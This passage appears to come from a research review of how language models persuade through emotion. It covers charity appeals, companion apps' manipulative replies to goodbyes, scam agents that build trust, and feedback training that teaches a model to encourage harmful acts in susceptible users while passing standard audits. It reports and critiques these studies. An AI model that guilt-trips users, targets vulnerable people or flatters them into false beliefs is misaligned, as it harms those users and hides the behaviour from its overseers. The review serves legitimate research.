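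The posts differed much more in their wording than in the money they raised. GPT-4.5 used more positive language than the humans, by over one standard deviation, and more moral language, but its negative tone didn't differ significantly from theirs. This fits the audit of everyday advice, in which models used encouragement more often than fear or guilt. The positive tone may not explain the extra money, because the model's posts also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Length is unlikely to explain it, because the model's posts, which averaged 36 words, raised more money than both the trained writers' longer posts and the laypeople's shorter ones.

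Models and humans are even closer when they persuade through stories. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, had GPT-4 write its own versions of stories that researchers had used in earlier studies and campaigns. In three experiments, the model's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers about as well as the originals, and they generally provoked less counter-arguing. Oddly, less counter-arguing didn't lead to more persuasion, possibly because the stories were consistent but less engaging, which is how Chu described AI writing in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. The model also had descriptions of the human stories to work from, so the experiments test its ability to tell a story rather than invent one.

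Few of these comparisons measured what readers felt. One that did, *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, found that people generally felt more empathy for human-written stories, but felt more for a story ChatGPT wrote in response to their own experience than for a human-written one retrieved from a collection. If that result holds, models that arouse more empathy than human writers may do so by fitting the story to the reader rather than by writing better prose.

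Charities can also have people edit what a model writes. University of Colorado Boulder's *Science behind successful holiday fundraising stories* (2025) describes a project in which a model rewrote medical fundraising pitches to shift from sadness to caring. Human reviewers corrected and refined the rewrites before anyone evaluated them, so any improvement was partly due to the reviewers.

### Appeals that readers know come from an AI

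The donors in the experiments by Caffier and colleagues didn't know that a model had written some of the posts. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three experiments by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues in which people did know. In the first, 345 people read a fundraiser's appeal for a seriously ill girl, written in the first person ("I") or the third ("she"). The researchers described the fundraiser as either human or AI. Participants could give any part of 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money.

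| Described as | Average gift, first person | Average gift, third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

Talhelm had predicted the opposite, expecting an AI that says "I" to seem strange. The better AI version raised nearly as much as the better human version, and chance could explain the 5-token gap between them. Because the experiment compares labels, it doesn't show that an AI can write a first-person appeal as well as a person can.

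The second experiment is unusual because it tested emotion against a rival explanation, the fundraiser's perceived credibility. The researchers measured both credibility and empathic concern, which is sympathy for someone who is suffering, and found that only empathic concern accounted for the pattern. In the third experiment, the pattern disappeared when the appeal was about an anonymous group instead of a named person, which also fits an explanation based on sympathy. As in the guilt studies, however, the cause remains somewhat uncertain.

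The size of the effect is a stronger reason for caution. If the four groups in the first experiment were equal in size, changing the voice shifted donations by about one standard deviation. That is more than three times the average effect of fear, even though little more than the pronouns changed. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before charities rely on it.

In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters by humans and by AI increased donations by similar amounts when AI was not mentioned. The increase disappeared when people learned that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a human's letter.

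Researchers disagree about whether AI labels make messages less persuasive in general. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that they often do, while Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that they don't. The disagreement may partly reflect differences in the kind of message. A count of families displaced by a flood is just as accurate if a model writes it, but "our hearts are breaking" is insincere if nobody felt anything.

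*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that readers saw less emotional empathy in advice labelled as AI-written (d = 0.21), although the actual author made no difference. The newsletter Science Says summarises six experiments in which people felt moral disgust at emotional company messages they knew an AI had written. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports that people also doubt positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. This would put models at a disadvantage when they use an encouraging tone, which is the tone they use most.

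A direct test would put the same labels on emotional and factual messages. *AI Disclosure in Strategic CSR Communication* comes close by testing labels on both stories and plain explanations of companies' good works. The AI labels made the messages seem less transparent but didn't change what people intended to do. But the experiment had 277 people in eight groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

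### Setting the results beside the human averages

It is tempting to convert the results for models to d and compare them with the averages for human appeals. In the petition trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. If 10% of the control group signed, 29.7% of the others did. The odds are then 0.11 and 0.42, the odds ratio is 3.80, and

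d = ln(3.80) × √3/π ≈ 0.74

If 30% of the control group signed, the same 19.7-point difference gives an odds ratio of 2.31 and a d of only 0.46. Both values of d are well above the average effect of fear appeals on behaviour (0.27), so a conversation with a model might seem about two or three times as effective as a fear appeal.

That conclusion would be wrong because, as explained earlier, the trial measures a whole persuasive conversation against an unrelated chat. Comparing the emotional strategies with the factual one in the same trial gives a very different answer:

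| Comparison in the petition trial | Difference in signing (points) | d if 10% of controls signed | d if 30% of controls signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any persuasive conversation and an unrelated chat | 19.7 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| An emotional strategy and issue information | 4.4 at most | 0.12 at most | 0.10 at most |

The second row is closer to the contribution of emotion, although the two strategies also differed in other ways.

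The same conversations raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, less than the average effect of fear appeals on attitudes (0.23). Someone could therefore use the same trial to argue that models are more persuasive than fear appeals, by reporting signatures, or less persuasive, by reporting opinions.

The contests with debaters and canvassers avoid these problems because humans and models faced the same people, issues and questions. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points, the models' effect of about 13 points would be a d of 0.52, and the human groups' effects would range from 0.19 to 0.39. These figures can be compared with one another, but not with the fear average, for the same reason that the petition results can't.

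An indirect comparison is possible where researchers have tested a model's appeal against a human appeal of the same kind. Human stories have an average effect of about 0.35 to 0.47. If a model's stories persuade about as well, as Chu and Liu found, they should have a similar effect. This reasoning assumes that the human stories in the direct test were about as good as those in the pooled studies. That is plausible, since they came from the same kind of research. For most other emotions, one of the two steps is missing:

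| Emotion | Average for human appeals (d) | Closest evidence on models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.29 | Less belief change in conversations where Gemini used fear, which is only a correlation | A model's frightening and mild messages, assigned at random |
| Guilt | 0.19 | The same negative correlation for guilt | A guilt appeal and a neutral one with the same facts |
| Anger | −0.06 for attitudes | A petition strategy that mixed outrage with empathy | A test of anger by itself |
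| Anticipated regret | No causal estimate | A petition strategy that raised signing by 16 to 21 points over an unrelated chat | The same conversation without the regret |
| Stories | 0.35 to 0.47 | Rough equality with human stories in Chu and Liu | A direct test of a model's story against the same facts without one |
| Hope and other positive emotions | No pooled estimate | More positive posts that raised slightly more money in Caffier and colleagues | Posts that differ only in tone |

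No study has yet compared people and models when both try to persuade by arousing the same emotion. For fear and guilt, the best guess is that a single written message from a model works about as well as one from a person, because the average difference between the two was close to zero in the pooled studies. But those studies compared political arguments, stories, propaganda, quiz advice and vaccination messages. They weren't designed to compare fear or guilt appeals, and their results varied enough that a model could be noticeably better or worse at either. The guess is even less reliable for conversations, where models outperformed people by arguing with facts.

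## Emotional tactics in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more when people keep talking. Their makers therefore have a different reason to use emotion than the persuaders in those contests, who wanted to change an opinion or get a donation. The most direct evidence comes from what the chatbots write when users say goodbye.

### Replies to a goodbye

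In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They started each one in a new account or chat so that earlier conversations couldn't affect it. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two coders then looked for six tactics in the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

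| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Share of all replies, five apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 13% |
| Emotional neglect (neediness and guilt) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 8% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 7% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% | 6% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 5% |
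| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | 1% |

(The shares of manipulative replies add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app with a mental health focus, used none. The paper's abstract gives a rate of 37% for all 1,200 farewells, but that figure leaves out Flourish. Including it lowers the rate to 31%.

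Some of these replies may not be manipulative, even though the coders agreed on how to classify them. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. Without the category that includes this reply, the rate across the other five apps would still be about 25%.

According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), users said goodbye in only about 11% to 20% of conversations, depending on the data. If 37% of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, such replies would appear in roughly 4% to 8% of conversations. People who talk for longer would see more of them, because on some apps users said goodbye in over half of their long conversations.

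### What kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics, assigned at random, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a one-line goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app or criticise it to others.

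| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app | Intent to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74* | 67* |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60* | 52* |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70* | 62* |

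*\* Significantly higher than after the neutral reply. All five tactics significantly increased seconds and messages.*

The paper's most quoted result is that the tactics led people to send up to 14 times more messages. That figure is for fear of missing out, and the baseline was very low. In absolute terms, "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people chatting for another 82 seconds and 3.4 messages. The Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment didn't test one of them, ignoring the goodbye.

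The comparison also favours the tactics, because the neutral reply ("Goodbye and take care") closed the conversation while the manipulative ones called for an answer. For example, if someone says they have one more thing to say, it would be odd not to ask what it is. A better comparison would include a reply that invites an answer without emotional pressure, such as an offer to summarise the conversation.

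People's next messages support this doubt. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of these conversations and answered politely in 43%. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too", and another asked, "Are you threatening me?" Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave again.

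The researchers also asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply:

- **Curiosity** helped to explain why fear of missing out kept people talking.
- **Anger** went with more messages and words under every tactic, but not with more time, which suggests short, irritated replies.
- **Guilt** explained none of the effects, even when Jessie wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- **Enjoyment** explained none of them either.

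De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter after a single short chat, since people feel guilty mainly towards those they are close to. The null result is therefore little evidence of how guilt would affect someone who has talked with the same companion for two years.

A further experiment with 1,160 people supported the curiosity explanation. The line about one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points but didn't change expected enjoyment, and it worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. But curiosity statistically accounted for only about 0.3 extra messages and 6 or 7 extra seconds, less than a tenth of what the line had added in the first experiment. Curiosity is hard to measure, so its true share may be larger, but the habit of answering when someone speaks to us could explain much of the rest. As in the petition trial, people rated their feelings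 only afterwards, so staying to chat may itself have raised the curiosity ratings.

### Longer chats and lower trust

The needy plea kept people for 26 more seconds, but it also raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 points. Time and message counts don't show this backlash because an annoyed reply such as "weirdo..." adds to them just as an affectionate one does.

Charities don't benefit from annoying people in this way, because an angry reader doesn't donate. That may be why blunt guilt looks more effective in the companion study than in research on human appeals, where messages that blamed the reader had almost no effect. The findings agree better on outcomes where anger hurts the persuader. In the companion study, the plea and the grabbed arm produced the strongest intentions to quit the app and to criticise it.

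None of the experiments measured trust directly. The closest measure was how manipulative people found the reply, and this rating most consistently predicted wanting to quit, criticise the company or hold it legally liable. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation through fear of missing out. The ratings support a weaker claim, because people found the fear-of-missing-out reply more manipulative than the neutral one but didn't hold it against the app.

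Recognising the tactic may protect users. A 2026 summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. If so, the "one more thing" line could lose its effect on regular users who have learned that nothing much follows it.

Nobody has shown that the same people stay longer and then quit the app for good. The participants who chatted with Jessie didn't say whether they would quit, and those who said had only read two lines from a fictional app. People attached to a companion might forgive a plea to stay, or even welcome it.

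However, the plea could reduce a company's total use. Suppose users chat for ten minutes a day and receive the plea once a day. An extra 26 seconds is about 4% more use, so total use falls if the plea drives away more than about 4% of users. A company that calculated this would have reason to drop the pleas and keep the cliffhangers, which carried no measurable penalty. Fear of bad publicity is therefore unlikely to eliminate cliffhangers, the tactic that keeps people chatting longest.

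### Four weeks with a warmer model

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity or subtracting them from it. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

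Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned both the versions and each person's topic, which was either personal matters or British politics. They gave only some of the models a memory of earlier chats. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
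| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | The benefit of the warmer models shrank |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with warmer models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with warmer models |
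| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it. The warmest version put some of them off, much as the neediest farewell messages did.

A month with a warmer model didn't make people feel better or worse overall. The effect was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) on loneliness and social connection. These intervals rule out all but very small average effects. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06), whichever model they used.

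Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. That is below the 28% expected if the two had changed independently, since by the published figures wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

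The evidence for wanting is also mostly self-reported. Sadness rose largely in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. The trial's schedule also required them to come back each day. In the one behavioural test, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, but the rate didn't differ significantly between the warmer and colder models on average.

A short test can still mislead a developer, because the warmer models' lead in the trial was nearly three times as large on the first day as after a month.

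### Where the tactics come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewell tactics come from developers' instructions or from training. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers regard them as part of the apps' default behaviour. They also take Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter. That is plausible, but Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its model, characters and instructions.

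Several causes could produce the same plea to stay, and they would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | How it would work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A designer's instruction | The app's hidden prompt tells the model to delay departures | The pleas vanish when the same model runs without the prompt |
| Training on engagement | The developer rewards replies that lead to longer chats | The pleas become more common after that stage of training, above all the most effective ones |
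| Imitation of human dialogue | The model writes what clingy people and fictional lovers write | The model makes the same pleas before any training on engagement |
| The character's description | The user or the app has chosen a possessive character | Possessive characters plead and gentle ones on the same app don't |

The audit offers weak evidence that the farewells came from imitation or the choice of character rather than from training on engagement. Fear of missing out held people longest, so training on engagement should have made it the most common tactic, but it made up 16% of the manipulative replies, fewer than the needy pleas, which held people for the shortest time. The most common tactic, "You're leaving already?", is also something people say to one another, and describing grabbing someone's arm is typical of online role-play. The evidence is weak because the tactics may work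 differently on regular users than on strangers in an experiment.

Kirk and colleagues argue that a different kind of training may be responsible. Developers often train models on people's preferences between replies in single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing. That could help explain why models have become more relationship-seeking. In tests of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, scores for such behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on preferences explains the pleas less well, because people who saw them mostly disliked them and would presumably have rated them poorly. Training that rewarded longer chats would favour the pleas.

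The causes can also combine, for instance if a company promotes a possessive character after noticing that users stay longer with it. Outsiders can compare characters on the same app, but they would need the company's prompts, training records and internal tests to tell whether anyone intended the result. The cause affects the remedy, because a company can delete an instruction in minutes but may have to train the model further to remove a habit it learned in training.

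### Audits in 2026

De Freitas and colleagues took the lines for their experiments from the audit, so the audit must predate May 2025, when the experiments began. The audit also covered a small part of the market. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Its review of five popular apps found many dark patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests), along with game-like features that encourage use. That review examined the apps' interfaces rather than their replies when users say goodbye.

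Users still reported needy messages from AI companions. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common this is, because they recruited partly from people who had already posted about their experiences, and some of the relationships were over.

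*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations to see how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. A question can show concern or make it harder for a user to leave, so these categories don't reveal whether Replika was keeping users from leaving.

Newer tests look for the tactics themselves. The rubric in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers cliffhangers and guilt language such as "I thought you forgot about me". It also counts "Feel free to reach out anytime" as an engagement hook, so a rate based on it would include much milder remarks than the farewell audit did. *CompanionSafe* (2026) checks whether a model respects a simulated user's wish to leave. In one of its published examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lets the user go without any pressure, but a single dialogue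 with a general-purpose model is not evidence of how PolyBuzz or Talkie behaves.

None of these studies repeats the 2025 test on the same apps, so they can't show whether the 37% rate has risen or fallen. Repeating it would take only 200 short conversations per app. Researchers could add longer conversations and established accounts to see whether the pleas become more frequent once a user has something to lose by leaving.

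## Audiences that are easier to sway or harm

De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps' pleas to stay on adults from the general population. Regular users receive such pleas far more often. They may also be lonelier or more attached to the chatbot, so the same plea might hold them longer or hurt them more. People call such groups vulnerable, a word that covers three different claims:

| Claim | In the invented flood appeal | Evidence that would support it |
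|---|---|---|
| The group is easier to persuade | The guilt appeal raises donations more among pensioners than among students | A larger effect in one group than in the other |
| The same persuasion harms the group more | Both groups give equally often, but the pensioners then go without heating | Worse consequences after the same message |
| A model treats the group differently | The chatbot uses guilt only on people who mention living alone | Different replies to users who differ only in that detail |

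One claim can be true without the others. A pensioner who refuses to give may still feel worse afterwards than a student who gives.

### Older adults and positive messages

Older people pay more attention to pleasant material than younger people do, so a hopeful appeal might work better on them than a frightening one. *Meta-Analysis of the Age-Related Positivity Effect* (Reed, Chan and Mikels, 2014) pooled 100 studies with 7,129 people and found that older adults favoured positive over negative material in attention and memory, while younger adults did the reverse. The usual explanation is that people who sense they have less time left care more about feeling good now.

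This preference seems to take some mental effort. It is larger when people can look at the material freely, and earlier experiments found it mainly in older adults who had good control over their attention and no second task to distract them. Reed and colleagues left out people with severe cognitive impairment. The preference may therefore be weakest in the older people whom a scammer could most easily confuse. Depression may weaken it too. *Age-related reductions in arousal-enhanced memory are moderated by trait emotion regulation* found no preference in an online sample with relatively high depression scores. However, the oldest third of that sample averaged only 60 years old, and the preference is clearest in people over 70.

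People can also notice a message without acting on it. *Age and information preference* (Rutt, Isaacowitz and Freund, 2022) reports three studies of decisions about health and leisure in which people of all ages preferred neutral sources of information to positive or negative ones.

The closest pooled test of persuasion didn't find that positive messages work better on older people either. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes, intentions* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,355 inactive adults. Some people read about the benefits of exercising (a gain frame) and others about the disadvantages of not exercising (a loss frame). Gain frames had no significant overall advantage in changing behaviour (0.15 standard deviations, interval −0.04 to 0.34), but they did have one among adults under 60 (0.38, interval 0.13 to 0.63). This is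 the opposite of what we would expect from older people's preference for positive material.

Age may not be the reason, because some of the older participants were also ill. Jiang and colleagues cite two trials, with older diabetics and with people who had spinal cord injuries, in which loss frames worked better. They rate the certainty of the evidence on behaviour as low. A gain frame is also only loosely related to a hopeful appeal, since "exercising regularly can help you lose weight" need not make anyone feel hopeful. Findings on children are just as mixed. According to *Message Framing Effects on Helping Behavior as a Function of Age*, gain frames improved children's food choices in one study, while loss frames were better at persuading them to save water in another.

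### Anxious, helpless and defensive readers

A heavy smoker has more reason than a non-smoker to dispute a warning about lung cancer. The extended parallel process model predicts that people who feel both threatened and helpless will react defensively in this way. If that prediction is right, frightening messages would work worst on the people who most need to act.

The trials with diabetics and people with spinal cord injuries suggest the opposite. Jiang and colleagues propose that people with chronic conditions see more risk in staying inactive and so respond more to hearing about that risk. But a reminder that inactivity leads to weight gain is a mild threat, so these two trials can't show how such people would respond to a severe one.

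Pooled studies provide more evidence about messages that convey helplessness than about readers who already feel helpless. The experiments that Peters and colleagues pooled, for instance, raised or lowered efficacy by changing the text. Someone who has failed to quit smoking five times may not believe a sentence that says quitting is possible. Such reassurance made no detectable difference on average, but that average includes many people who never needed reassuring, so it could hide a benefit for people who doubt themselves.

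The same problem affects the evidence on anxiety and existing distress. An experiment on 110 students usually contributes one average to a meta-analysis, even if the anxious students reacted quite differently from the calm ones. The association between fear appeals and the share of women has this weakness too, since it compares samples rather than women with men. Researchers can measure each reader's anxiety in a single experiment, but the meta-analysis averages for fear, guilt and anger are a poor guide to how an anxious or distressed person will respond. They are also a poor guide to how older people will respond, because the participants in the fear studies were mostly young.

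### Older adults and a chatbot's counterarguments

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT sways older people more than younger people. The researchers asked 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. One version of the dilemma involved pulling a switch to divert a trolley, and the other involved pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants then read aloud a ChatGPT argument against their answer and answered again.

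| | Students who reversed their answer | Older adults who reversed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The difference between the age groups wasn't significant overall (p = 0.08), and it has a margin of error of about 16 points in each dilemma. But older adults did change their ratings significantly more in the switch dilemma. Among the older adults, those who reversed their answer about the footbridge scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests.

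Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that age may not be the cause, because 84% of the students had used a language model before and only 12% of the older adults had. The study also had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some people may have reversed because they were wavering. That could help explain why people with low confidence in their first answer reversed more often in the switch dilemma. They probably chose ratings near the middle of the six-point scale, where moving one point can count as a reversal.

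The experiment can't show that older adults are more open to emotional appeals, because the researchers had asked for logical arguments without emotional appeals. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) has a better design for that purpose. It gave a voice assistant one of four personalities for 140 older adults, varying only the wording, not the facts or the neutral voice. But the participants rated how they perceived an assistant in illustrated scenarios, so the study doesn't show which wording would have persuaded them.

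Older people may fall for more scam messages because they answer more messages overall, not because they are easier to fool. In one test described in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), scam text messages succeeded with 25% of people over 45 and 4% of those aged 18 to 24. But another study in the same review found that age made little difference to how well people told real messages from fake ones.

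### The same lead in most groups

The strongest evidence against large differences between audiences comes from the contests with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided the participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 overlapping groups. The models' lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two characteristics reliably changed the lead, which was larger among people who began less favourable to the proposal and among those who knew less about the issue.

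This is good evidence that the models' advantage doesn't depend on a few gullible people. It is much weaker evidence that everyone is equally easy to persuade, because it concerns the gap between human and model persuaders. Suppose humans shift calm people's views by 5 points and anxious people's by 15, while models shift them by 11 and 21. The models lead by 6 points in both groups, even though the anxious people are two to three times as easy to persuade.

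The participants were also survey volunteers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't choose to take part may respond differently. Someone who has just lost a partner or can't stop panicking is unlikely to sign up for a paid chat about British policy. A crisis may pass in days or weeks, so even a large sample will include few people who are in one. If 1% of the participants were in crisis and the models shifted their attitudes twice as much as everyone else's, the average effect would rise by only about 0.13 points. Dividing the sample by age, politics or personality wouldn't identify them either. A person who resists persuasion on policy might still give in to a chatbot that offers comfort, which none of the three attitude experiments tested.

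### Adolescents and lonely users

Adolescents seem to like a chatbot that sounds as though it cares. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short chats about a student being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot told the student "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it gave similar advice but noted that AI has no feelings. Among participants who preferred one version or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm version and 14% the plain one. Participants also trusted the warm version more and felt closer to it, but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

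Adolescents who preferred the warm version reported more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the plain one. On an anxiety scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10, those who preferred the warm version scored 51, about the same as the average young person. Those who preferred the plain version, a group of only about 35, scored 45, which is calmer than average. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the warm style especially appeals to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents is therefore stronger than these scores support. The adolescents only read the chats, so the study doesn't show whether the warm chatbot would have changed what they did.

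The evidence is inconsistent on whether companion chatbots harm lonely people more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies that link heavy use to greater loneliness and emotional dependence, some in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and some with no measurable effect. It concludes that the effect appears to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use. The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't establish that heavy use causes harm, because lonely people may use companions more in the first place.

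Randomised trials avoid that problem. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of a warmer model on emotional health after four weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. But the average effect can be near zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. It would be zero, for example, if 95% of users gained 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing and the other 5% lost 0.38.

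Neither these studies nor the 2026 experiments with older adults tested a model's use of an assigned emotional appeal, such as guilt or fear, against a neutral message. There may be no such trial yet with adolescents, older adults or lonely users.

### Scammers who look for loneliness

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks befriending or courting someone online and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of whom had been trafficked. The operators look for targets who have money, seem lonely, reply eagerly and show little scepticism, and they drop the others early. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, as well as a relationship they believed was real.

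The interviews show that scammers consider lonely people profitable. That could be because loneliness makes people easier to persuade, or because lonely people keep replying long enough to hear the pitch. All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 said that scam operators used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment on WhatsApp to test whether a model could win a target's trust by itself. Each of the 22 participants chatted daily with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added typing errors and delays. Both followed a plan of emotional support drawn from scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

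Participants trusted the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. They also complied with the model more often (46% vs. 18%), but this result is less convincing than the one for trust. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so people may have found one app more useful. The compliance gap is also about ten people against four, which would be significant in an exact test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's.

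The model may have gained trust through attention more than through any particular emotional tactic. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners chatted as part of their normal work and may have been less eager to do it all day. Since both the model and the human partners offered emotional support, the experiment compares the two as sources of support and can't show what the support itself contributed.

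The participants came mostly from a university community, and the researchers had screened them for severe distress. Gressel and colleagues argue that scammers' usual targets would be more at risk because they know less about technology. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing lonely and less lonely people, and 22 participants are too few for that.

### Models that single out susceptible users

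A model can learn to treat susceptible people differently even if nobody intends it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how this could happen when a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had Llama 3 8B act as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Another model played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

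Most of the simulated users rewarded the model for sensible advice. A minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others sensible advice.

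The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so the model could use any detail that predicted a user's ratings as a cue, without understanding vulnerability. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity missed the change because they didn't contain the cues. Adding safety examples to the training helped little, and filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

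The tactic it learned was mostly encouragement, which is also common in models' ordinary replies about mental health. An auditor counting tactics would give the same label to encouraging someone to see a doctor and encouraging them to take drugs. To detect targeting, auditors would have to send a model the same request with different user descriptions and compare what it encourages each user to do.

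Williams and colleagues designed the gameable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can produce if such people exist, but not how common they are or whether any company's model has learned to target them.

Newer evidence suggests that a model can also fail sad users without being trained on their ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, using replies reworded to sound warmer but meant to keep the same content. They asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers, sometimes adding a feeling, a false belief or both. In a typical message, the user felt down and believed that the Earth is flat.

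| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and any emotion | 12.1 |

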